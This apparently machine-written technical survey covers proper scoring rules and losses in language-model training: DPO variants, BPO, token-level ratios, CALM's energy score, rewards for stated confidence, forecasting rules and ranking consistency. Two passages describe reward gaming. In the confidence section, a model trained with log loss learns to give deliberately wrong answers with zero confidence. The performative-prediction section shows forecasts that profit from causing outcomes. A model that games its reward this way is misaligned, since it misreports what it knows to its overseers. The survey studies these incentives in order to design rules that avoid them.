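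| a | Best gap is infinite above η = | Loss differs from exponential for gaps below | Win rate against exponential loss (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 53.0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | −1.10 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 0.96 | −1.61 | 44.6 |

With a = 3, the blue-sky pair is already past the threshold. Its best gap is infinite, as is that of a pair with a preference probability of 0.99, so no link can recover both probabilities from the gap. The loss is still classification-calibrated, but training on both orders does not give it the strict properness that the theorem guarantees. Adding the matching half would restore a best gap of 0.85 for the blue-sky pair.

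The experiment used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and averaged the results of two runs. Each run trained on 1,600 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, in 200 steps of eight pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, another Google model, judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2. That benchmark has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a single win rate a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to that error.

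As a increases, the modified loss approaches exponential loss, so the win rate should approach 50%. With a = 10, the two losses differ only when a recorded winner has a gap below −1.61, yet this version's win rate is the furthest from 50%. Variation between runs may explain much of the differences in win rate. The comparison also leaves out DPO. Zhou and colleagues call it a toy experiment and do not intend it to support firm conclusions.

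### Target margins as abstention

The framework also provides an interpretation of SimPO's target margin. Adding a constant γ to one penalty of a proper loss leaves the loss proper but shifts its canonical link. With log loss, this turns −ln σ(d) into −ln σ(d − γ), the form SimPO uses. In the corresponding choice model, annotators choose the first response with probability σ(d − γ) and the second with probability σ(−d − γ). When γ is positive, these add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that annotators abstain.

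Economists usually model abstention with an "outside option", a third alternative that people take when neither of the others is good enough. Zhou and colleagues' annotators instead abstain because they can't compare the two responses, however good both may be.

For a reward difference of 1 and a margin of 1, the model predicts that annotators choose the first response 50% of the time, choose the second 12% of the time, and abstain 38% of the time. If the dataset leaves out the abstentions, the first response wins 81% of the recorded comparisons. Minimising SimPO's loss on these records gives a reward difference of 2.21, more than twice the true value.

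The cause is again the missing half of the loss. The proper loss behind the margin scores whether an annotator chose the first response, and an abstention counts as not choosing it. SimPO does not train on those abstentions. A trainer who recorded them could score two events for each pair, whether the annotator chose the first response and whether they chose the second, and would recover the difference of 1. If only the decisions are available, log loss should use the probability σ(d − γ) / (σ(d − γ) + σ(−d − γ)). If annotators had to choose a winner for every pair, there were no abstentions for the margin to represent.

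### Length normalisation as an average

Zhou and colleagues also derive SimPO's correction for length, the average log probability per token. To represent all the tokens with a single probability, they choose the one with the lowest total Bregman divergence from the tokens' probabilities. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is SimPO's average.

Another divergence, the Itakura-Saito divergence, leads to the harmonic mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.30 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The logarithm of the harmonic mean equals the log probability of the whole response plus a multiple of its length. Some other methods correct DPO for length by adding such a term, but the multiple depends on the token probabilities, so using one constant for every response is only an approximation.

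The derivation explains where the averages could come from, but they still aren't a policy, because they don't generally sum to 1 over all responses. If a model writes two tokens and chooses each from two equally likely options, there are four possible responses, each with a probability of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 0.5. The means add up to 2, and for ten tokens they would add up to 512. The theorem about penalties requires a probability distribution over responses, so it doesn't carry over to averaged probabilities without further argument.

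### Matching likelihood ratios

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bregman preference optimization (BPO), a family of objectives with the same optimum as DPO. BPO comes from the statistical problem of estimating the ratio between two probability densities from samples of each.

For preferences, the ratio is the odds against the recorded winner, (1 − η)/η, which is 0.43 for the blue-sky pair when the short explanation wins. The policy's version is R = e^(−d), where d is the winner's reward gap. BPO measures the distance between the two ratios with a Bregman divergence, which requires the designer to choose a convex function h.

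The true ratio is unknown, but training doesn't need it. In the expected divergence, the probability η of a recorded win multiplies the ratio (1 − η)/η, which leaves 1 − η, the probability of the reversed label. The term with the unknown ratio therefore becomes an average over reversed records, for which the policy's ratio is 1/R. The resulting loss on a recorded win is

R h′(R) − h(R) − h′(1/R).

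Different choices of h give DPO and three other objectives. The names KLIEP and LSIF come from older methods for estimating density ratios.

| Objective | Loss on a recorded win |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | ln(1 + e^(−d)) |
| KLIEP | e^(−d) − d |
| LSIF | e^(−2d) − 2e^d |
| Scaled Basu's power (SBA) | e^(−(λ+1)d)/(4(λ + 1)) − e^(λd)/(4λ) |

For each of these losses, the best gap is the log-odds of η, so the ordinary sigmoid recovers the preference probability. This follows from differentiating the general loss, whose slopes satisfy φ′(−d) = e^d φ′(d) for any h. That is the condition for using one function on both label orders under the Bradley-Terry model. KLIEP is the exponential loss with its missing half added. With BPO, the training loss can therefore vary as the third theorem seemed to allow, but only for one choice curve.

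Kim and colleagues prove that the minimiser is unique and equals DPO's, assuming the Bradley-Terry model and a function h that is strictly convex and twice continuously differentiable. The proof also requires a policy flexible enough to match every ratio, data that cover every pair of responses with both label orders possible, and a reference policy that gives every response a positive probability. Real preference datasets fall far short of the required coverage, as they do for DPO.

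Since h does not affect the optimum, any difference in results must come from how training approaches the optimum. In SBA, which Kim and colleagues designed, the constant λ controls which pairs have the most influence. The factor of 4 makes the first training step the same size as DPO's. The table below gives the size of the gradient with respect to the reward gap of a recorded winner.

| Objective | Gap −2 | Gap 0 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
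| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| SBA, λ near 0 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 0.5 | 5.11 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 3.05 |

At λ = −0.5, SBA is exponential loss applied to half the gap. At λ = 0.5, the gradient grows again for pairs that the policy already predicts confidently. If the data contain both labels for a pair, their opposing gradients balance. If the data contain only one, the gap grows at an increasing rate and the loss has no lower bound. The single-label problem is therefore worse than under DPO, where the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. The proof excludes this case by assuming that either response can win in any comparison.

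The method did well in practice. Kim and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those that annotators had preferred and with those of the model before preference training. They also measured entropy, which is higher when the text is more varied. The table includes two rival methods, f-DPO and f-PO. f-DPO keeps log loss for training but changes the penalty, which also changes the optimal policy. f-PO is designed to match DPO's optimal policy under other divergences, but it uses an approximation for pairwise data that loses the guarantee.

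| Method | Wins against preferred responses (%) | Wins against starting model (%) | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.01 |
| f-DPO, best version | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.37 |
| f-PO, best version | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.53 |

The rival methods won more often than DPO by producing less varied text, while SBA improved both win rate and variety. When Kim and colleagues varied λ, results at −0.5 were close to DPO's, and win rate and variety both improved up to a point as λ increased. KLIEP and LSIF have the same optimum as SBA but barely improved on DPO's win rates, so the optimum alone doesn't explain SBA's success. On summarisation with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, SBA's summaries beat the preferred summaries 61% of the time, compared with 47% for DPO's.

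Their highest scores come from adding BPO to SimPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 55.9% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.5% to 38.0%. The proof may not cover this version, because it requires that swapping two responses turns R into 1/R. If the combined loss keeps SimPO's margin γ, the ratio is e^(γ−d) for one order and e^(γ+d) for the other, so their product is e^(2γ) instead of 1.

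### Ratios for individual tokens

BPO compares whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) extends BPO to individual tokens. At each step, it compares the winner's next token with the loser's, each given the preceding text in its own response. A Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the winner's token is better, and the loss averages BPO's formula over the steps until the shorter response ends.

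In DPO, both responses answer the same prompt, so β ln Z cancels in the reward gap. Here it doesn't cancel after the responses first differ, because the two next tokens then follow different texts, each with its own Z. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities therefore needs a correction of Z for the losing text divided by Z for the winning text. If the winning text is already much better, this correction keeps the method from crediting the next token with the whole difference.

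Nguyen and colleagues estimate the correction in two ways. TBPO-Q trains a small additional network to predict ln Z from the language model's internal state. TBPO-A scores each token by its advantage over the average next token, which replaces ln Z with a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference policy and the optimal one. Since the optimal policy is unknown, TBPO-A uses the current policy instead. They prove that, with exact corrections and a flexible enough model, the minimiser is the optimal policy for their token-level objective.

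The weak point is the labels, because annotators compare whole responses, not individual tokens. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring a text is the product of the probabilities at its steps. If the winner's token is better with probability 0.7 at each of two steps, the product is 0.49, and the product for the opposite result is 0.09. For an annotator who always chooses one response, the two probabilities should sum to 1, but these sum to 0.58. After 20 steps, even the larger product is only 0.0008. Without separate token labels, a strictly proper loss at each step estimates how often the response containing that token wins overall. Nguyen and colleagues reply that the comparisons depend on the text so far and are not just copies of the final label, but they also describe the method as a surrogate.

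The surrogate performed well on six tests of general ability, including school mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

BPO scored slightly below DPO on these tests for both models, despite its advantage in judged conversations. The token-level versions did better than both, and their similar scores suggest that the way of estimating the correction matters little. On GSM8K, the mathematics test, Llama scored 79.22 with TBPO-A and 74.20 with DPO. In dialogues from Anthropic's dataset, the token-level versions also won more often than the other methods, with shorter responses.

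## Training models to state or match probabilities

Before preference training, a model learns to predict ordinary text, and this stage uses a proper loss too. Trainers also use proper losses to teach models to state how confident they are in an answer or how likely a future event is.

### Next-token prediction

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the text so far. If 20% of texts begin with "The", and 5% of those continue with "sky", then 1% of texts begin with "The sky". *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probabilities of both human text and the model's text as such products. A model with all the right conditional probabilities therefore has the right distribution over whole texts.

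The usual training loss is log loss on each token. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole text. Log loss is strictly proper, so the expected total is lowest only when the model's next-token probabilities match the true ones after every prefix that occurs in the data.

The loss does not constrain a model's predictions after beginnings that never occur in human text. A perfect model would never write such a beginning, but a real model will. If it has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a token that no human text would contain there, about 63% of its texts will include at least one such token within the first 100 tokens.

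Other proper losses can replace log loss, but with more than two outcomes they need more than the probability of the outcome that occurred. For whole texts this is impractical. For a single token it is easy, because the model already computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) therefore applies the Brier and spherical scores token by token. If x is the token that occurred and the sums run over the vocabulary, the two losses are

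Brier: Σp(v)² − 2p(x), and spherical: −p(x)/√(Σp(v)²).

The Brier loss is the sum of squared errors from the previous section, minus a constant. The spherical loss treats the predicted probabilities as a vector. Its expected value depends only on that vector's direction, and is lowest when it points the same way as the vector of true probabilities. The entries of each vector sum to 1, so two vectors with the same direction are identical.

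The three losses have the same minimiser but behave very differently at the start of training. Suppose an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. The gradient on the correct token's score is almost 1 in magnitude for log loss, but only 0.00004 for the Brier loss. Optimisers that rescale gradients can partly compensate for the small gradient, but the Brier loss is better suited to a model that already predicts reasonably well.

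### Models that predict vectors

Some newer language models produce vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of tokens. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM, a model trained to produce the next vector. Each vector has 128 numbers and represents four tokens, so CALM needs a quarter as many steps to write a text. Because there are infinitely many possible vectors, CALM can't list their probabilities. It can only draw samples, so it can't be trained with log loss.

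Shao and colleagues train it with the *energy score*, a strictly proper scoring rule that needs nothing but samples. Written as a loss, it is

2E|x − y| − E|x − x′|,

where y is the actual vector, x and x′ are independent samples from the model, and the bars denote distance. The first term favours samples close to the actual vector, and the second favours variety.

The rain example shows why the loss needs both terms. Let the outcome be 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, with a true probability of 0.7, and let the model draw 1 with probability p. The first term has an expected value of 2(0.7 − 0.4p), which is twice the expected absolute loss, and minimizing it alone would give p = 1. The second term subtracts 2p(1 − p), the probability that two samples differ. The expected loss is then 2(p − 0.7)² + 0.42, which is smallest at p = 0.7. In this case the energy score is twice the squared loss.

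Evaluation has the same difficulty as training, because the standard measure is based on log loss. Shao and colleagues propose BrierLM, which estimates the Brier score from two sampled continuations. It adds a point for each sample that matches the real text and subtracts one if the samples match each other. Without the subtraction, the score would again reward a model for always writing its most probable continuation. The final score combines results for stretches of one to four tokens, and higher is better. For ordinary language models, where both measures are available, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss.

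CALM and ordinary models were trained on about 230 billion tokens. The table gives compute in units of 10²⁰ operations for training and 10⁸ operations per generated token.

| Model | Parameters | Training cost | Generation cost | BrierLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Ordinary, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Ordinary, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
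| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

The largest CALM model predicts about as well as one would expect from an ordinary model trained with the same compute, and uses much less compute to generate text. It saves compute by grouping several tokens into each vector. With only one token per vector, CALM used more compute than an ordinary model and predicted less well. The energy score made the grouping possible but did not itself improve the predictions.

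In *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026) study models that start with random vectors and gradually remove the noise until each vector represents a token. At each step, the model predicts token probabilities and uses them to average the tokens' vectors. One existing method trains on the squared distance between this average and the correct token's vector. That loss is proper for the token probabilities but not strictly proper, because different probabilities can give the same average. For example, if four tokens have equal-length vectors pointing north, south, east and west, an even split between north and south averages to zero, as does an even split between east and west. Real models have the same problem because they have far more tokens (50,257) than numbers in each vector (768).

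Jiang and colleagues applied the Brier loss to the probabilities instead. Starting from the same pretrained model, they trained with each loss for about 614 million more tokens, keeping the token vectors fixed. The results are perplexities (exponentials of the average log loss per token), so lower is better. "Generated" is GPT-2 large's perplexity on the model's own text, and "human" is the model's perplexity on held-out text. OpenWebText and LM1B are text collections.

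| Training loss | OpenWebText, generated | OpenWebText, human | LM1B, generated | LM1B, human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared distance between vectors | 43.71 | 40.41 | 83.63 | 54.38 |
| Log | 53.59 | 38.39 | 89.87 | 46.36 |
| Brier | 34.87 | 41.62 | 80.08 | 55.45 |

The Brier loss gave the best generated text by this measure, and log loss gave the best predictions of human text. These are estimated upper bounds, and a second way of scoring the human text puts Brier slightly ahead on OpenWebText. The generated-text measure is not a proper score for the model, since a model could do well on it by always writing the text to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability. The human-text measure is based on log loss, so it may favour models trained with that loss.

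### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also write its confidence as text, for example by ending an answer with "0.7". Next-token training does not make this number accurate, because it teaches the model which numbers people write rather than how often its own answers are right. Reinforcement learning can score the number directly.

The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and nothing discourages the model from claiming certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. With c = 1 for a correct answer, c = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the confidence, the reward is

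c − (q − c)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the rain example. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, and that reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With q = p, an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49, while one with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09.

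Both parts of the reward are necessary. Under the squared error alone, the 70% answer has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model that already answered well using only the squared error, its accuracy fell to zero.

Log loss is also strictly proper, but using it for the second part breaks the incentive to answer well, as the expected rewards at honest confidence show.

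| Probability that the answer is right | With squared loss | With log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, an answer that is right half the time scores 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.19, which is less than the 0 the model gets for giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. The model should therefore give a real answer only if that answer has at least a 65% chance of being right.

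To see which losses avoid this, let λ be the reward for a correct answer. If the model reports its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is λp − H(p), where H is the lowest achievable expected loss. The slope of this reward is λ + ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p), or λ plus the canonical link. For squared loss the link is 2p − 1, which never falls below −1, so λ = 1 is enough to keep the slope from going negative. For log loss the link is the log-odds, which has no lower limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper loss always works with a large enough λ, and that with log loss no finite λ works for every p. A larger λ still helps log loss in practice. At λ = 5, deliberate errors raise the expected reward only when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being correct. The trainer can also treat any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001, in which case λ = 7 removes the problem.

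### Experiments with stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third. To measure *expected calibration error*, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other datasets of questions on subjects including trivia, mathematics and science.

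| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, calibration error | Other datasets, accuracy (%) | Other datasets, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and separate classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate classifier, a second large model trained with log loss to predict whether the first model's answer is right, did nearly as well. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, the combined reward lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%.

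A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence carries little information about individual questions. A model that answered 62.1% of questions correctly and always stated a confidence of 0.621 would have no calibration error and an average squared error of 0.235. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, so its confidence does distinguish better answers from worse ones, but less sharply than its calibration error of 0.03 might suggest.

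The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Without this analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, while the correctness-trained model had an error of 0.34 even when it wrote the same kind of analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. A simpler reward, which gives half a point for declining to answer, left the error at 0.31. It trains a model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above one half.

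To test the warning about log loss, Damani and colleagues built a task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next. With squared loss, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With log loss, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. Log loss caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% and calibration error was 0.07, both slightly worse than with squared loss. They think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompts may matter too, since in the artificial task the model was told that it could give the invalid answer with zero confidence and did not have to discover this itself.

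Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to apply the calibration reward to the analysis and the stated confidence but not to the answer. This kept accuracy at 62.0% with a calibration error of 0.08.

### Five scoring rules for forecasting

When the trainer chooses the event to be predicted, the model can't gain by choosing an easier one, so log loss needs no correctness term. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared five strictly proper scoring rules in this setting. They collected 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether a candidate would win an election, and kept 965 for testing. They gave the model, GPT-OSS-120B, only articles from before a cutoff date, and it wrote its reasoning followed by a probability.

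Three of the rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from Buja and colleagues' family of weight functions. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it near one half.

For each question, the training algorithm sampled eight forecasts, subtracted the group's average score from each forecast's score, and made the above-average forecasts more likely. Standard versions of this algorithm also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it can make a proper score improper. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.7. After the division, the better forecast always scores 1 and the worse one −1, however small the original difference. The 0.7 forecast is better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time, so training would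 favour it over the true probability. Absolute loss exaggerates probabilities for the same reason.

The table shows the results on the test questions, with the sign of the log score reversed so that lower is better in every column.

| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
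| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

For comparison, always forecasting 0.285, the share of test events that happened, would give a Brier score of 0.204. Every trained model did better than the untrained one. The models trained with the log and Brier rewards each did best on the measure they were trained on, though the Brier-trained model's score was only slightly better than the next best (0.1648 against 0.1653).

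Turtel and colleagues explain the differences by the rules' shapes. Proper losses weigh errors differently, which matters because training compares imperfect forecasts. For example, suppose an event happens after one forecast of 0.02 and another of 0.10. Their log scores differ by 1.61, eight times the difference between forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55. For the Brier score, the ratio is only 1.5. Beta(8,8) barely distinguishes between low probabilities. Since most of the events did not happen, many of the true probabilities were presumably low, which may be why the Beta(8,8) reward did worst.

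The other differences are too small to rank the rules. The main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, the Brier reward no longer led on Brier score, averaging 0.1662 against 0.1651 for the log reward. The Brier reward's three runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider range than the gap between the best four rules in the table. The log reward was still better calibrated, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066. All five rules used the same training settings, and tuning the settings separately for each rule might change the order.

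One difference that persisted across the repeated runs was that training with the Brier reward produced forecasts containing more information about the outcomes, while the log reward produced forecasts with less bias and less random variation. Turtel and colleagues found this using a statistical model that divides forecasting errors into systematic bias, missing information and random variation. A developer who can average several forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier reward, because averaging removes some of the random variation. In the main comparison, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161 for the Brier-trained model and to 0.163 for the log-trained one.

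The clearest lesson for choosing a proper loss is to avoid one that puts little weight where the true probabilities lie. Among the four losses without this problem, an ordinary choice such as log or Brier achieved nearly all of the gain.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The news events in this experiment did not depend on the model's forecasts. But a published forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, and an ordinary proper loss then no longer ensures that an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the term *performative prediction* for such cases to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, and notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts do not affect outcomes.

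Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a concert will sell out, and a confident forecast attracts buyers. Let the true probability after publication be 0.3 + 0.5p. Only one forecast is accurate once people have read it: at p = 0.6, the concert sells out with probability 0.6. Under squared loss, the expected penalty is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

The accurate forecast has a penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1 has a penalty of 0.20, even though the concert then sells out only 80% of the time. A more certain event has a lower unavoidable loss, and here this reduction outweighs the added loss from the inaccurate forecast. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence benefits in the same way, by making the event it has to predict more certain. Log loss rules out a forecast of 1, but the forecast that minimizes it is about 0.82, still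 above the resulting true probability of 0.71.

Oesterheld and colleagues address the design of rules for this situation in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). For two outcomes, the calculus from the earlier sections shows what such a rule has to do. Write f(p) for the true probability after a forecast of p. The slope of the expected loss now has an extra term, because changing p also changes f(p). Setting the slope to zero gives

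p − f(p) = f′(p) ψ(p)/w(p),

where w is the weight function and ψ is the canonical link, ℓ₀ − ℓ₁. The left-hand side is the forecaster's error. If forecasts have no influence, f′(p) is zero and so is the error. Otherwise a designer can reduce the error by making the weight large compared with the link. For example, let ψ(p) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, with z = 20(p − ½). Then ψ/w is never larger than 0.05 in size, and in the concert example the best forecast is 0.65, with a true probability of 0.625. But this loss has about 11,000 times as much weight at 0 and 1 as at one half, so a few surprising outcomes could dominate training.

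Even an honest forecast can be harmful if several forecasts would be accurate. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if a trusted forecaster says 0.05, but with probability 0.99 if the forecaster says 0.99, because depositors will rush to withdraw. Both forecasts would be accurate, but under squared loss the first has an expected loss of 0.0475 and the second 0.0099, so the scoring rule rewards the forecaster for causing the failure.

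Competition between forecasters can remove that reward. If two forecasters predict the same event and each receives the other's loss minus their own, the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for both and cancels, so neither gains merely by making the event more certain. *Joint Scoring Rules* develops this kind of zero-sum competition for forecasts that guide a decision.

Suppose a concert organiser asks an expert for the probability of selling out at each of two venues and books the better one. Nobody learns whether the other venue would have sold out, so the expert can understate its chances without penalty. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker cannot rely on such forecasts from a single expert to choose the best action. Chen and colleagues showed a year later that accurate forecasts are possible if the organiser chooses at random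 and gives every venue some chance, which means sometimes booking the worse one. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert choose the venue and receive a share of the resulting benefit, which gives the expert a reason to choose well.

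## Limited models and tasks that need only a ranking

Strict properness helps a developer who needs probabilities and has a model that can express them. But many developers use a preference model only to choose the best of several responses, and no real model can express every set of probabilities.

### When the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model does not have to predict preference probabilities. It needs only *order consistency*: if one response has a higher true reward than another, the model must give it a higher score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. (They published the paper in 2025 as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*.)

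They cannot observe true rewards, so they measure how often the model's ranking agrees with the annotators' choices. They assume that annotators choose correctly more often when the two rewards are further apart, as in Bradley-Terry and many other models. They then prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the choices probably ranks the true rewards correctly. The proof requires agreement above 85%, so it does not apply when annotators split 70–30, as they did over the blue sky, because no model can then agree with more than 70% of their choices. A flexible model can still learn the order from such data, because the ranking with the most agreement puts the majority's choice first.

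A simpler method is possible when pairwise probabilities aren't needed. Sun and colleagues label every winner 1 and every loser 0, ignore which responses were paired, and train an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier outputs the probability that a response wins, averaged over the responses it might be compared with. They use the log-odds as the reward.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with responses from six versions of Gemma and Llama models. They used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, with errors in 5% to 38% of the labels, and also used it to judge the results. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt. The classifier generally picked better responses than a Bradley-Terry reward model across datasets of 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels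 were wrong. The simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, so a false assumption about annotators can't explain that reward model's weaker results. Sun and colleagues suggest that predicting accurate pairwise probabilities may be harder than learning an order.

### What a penalised policy does with the gaps

Picking the best of 500 responses uses only the order of their scores. Training a policy with a KL penalty also uses how far apart the scores are, because the trained policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β is the strength of the penalty.

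Suppose a prompt has two responses, and annotators choose A over B with probability 0.8. The true reward gap is 1.39, so with β = 1 the policy multiplies A's odds by 4. The classifier learns win probabilities of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Their log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, so the reward gap doubles to 2.77 and the policy multiplies A's odds by 4² = 16.

If every gap between rewards doubles, doubling β corrects the policy. Other transformations preserve the order, but changing β does not correct the policy. In the following table, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β is 1. The last column is the expected true reward minus the penalty.

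| Rewards used in training | Best of several samples | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Reward minus penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True: 2, 1, 0 | A | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.31 |
| Doubled: 4, 2, 0 | A | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.19 |
| Cubed: 8, 1, 0 | A | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.91 |

The untrained reference policy scores 1.00 on the same measure. Training on the cubed rewards therefore leaves the developer worse off than not training, even though those rewards rank all three responses perfectly. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to uses such as choosing among samples. They avoided reinforcement learning in their experiments, partly because training a language model in every run would have cost too much. Their results therefore do not show how the classifier's rewards would affect a penalised policy.

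### Consistency within a model class

Order itself becomes harder to guarantee when the model is limited. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether a low training loss ensures a low *ranking error*, the share of recorded choices that the model gets wrong. They measure the excess of each quantity above the lowest value that any model in the class could reach on each pair separately. A loss is consistent within the class if some function Γ, with Γ(0) = 0, satisfies

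excess ranking error ≤ Γ(excess loss)

for every model in the class and every distribution of data. To be useful, Γ must also be close to zero when the excess loss is small.

Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss has no such function if, among other conditions, there are pairs of responses that every model in the class must score almost equally, such as near-synonyms. Suppose annotators always prefer the second of two responses, but no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. A model that scores both responses equally has a log loss of 0.693, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. The excess loss is only 0.005, but the first model has a ranking error of 1 because Mohri and Zhong treat a tie as a choice of the first response. Lowering the 0.01 limit can make the excess loss as small as we like, while the ranking error stays at 1.

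The model in the class with the lowest loss still ranks the pair correctly. The theorem rules out any single rate at which the ranking error must fall as the excess loss falls. The abstract of *Mind the Gap* makes the stronger claim that the ranking error can stay high even if the loss itself goes to zero. This is wrong for DPO, where a misranked pair always has a loss of at least 0.693, so the share of misranked pairs can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693.

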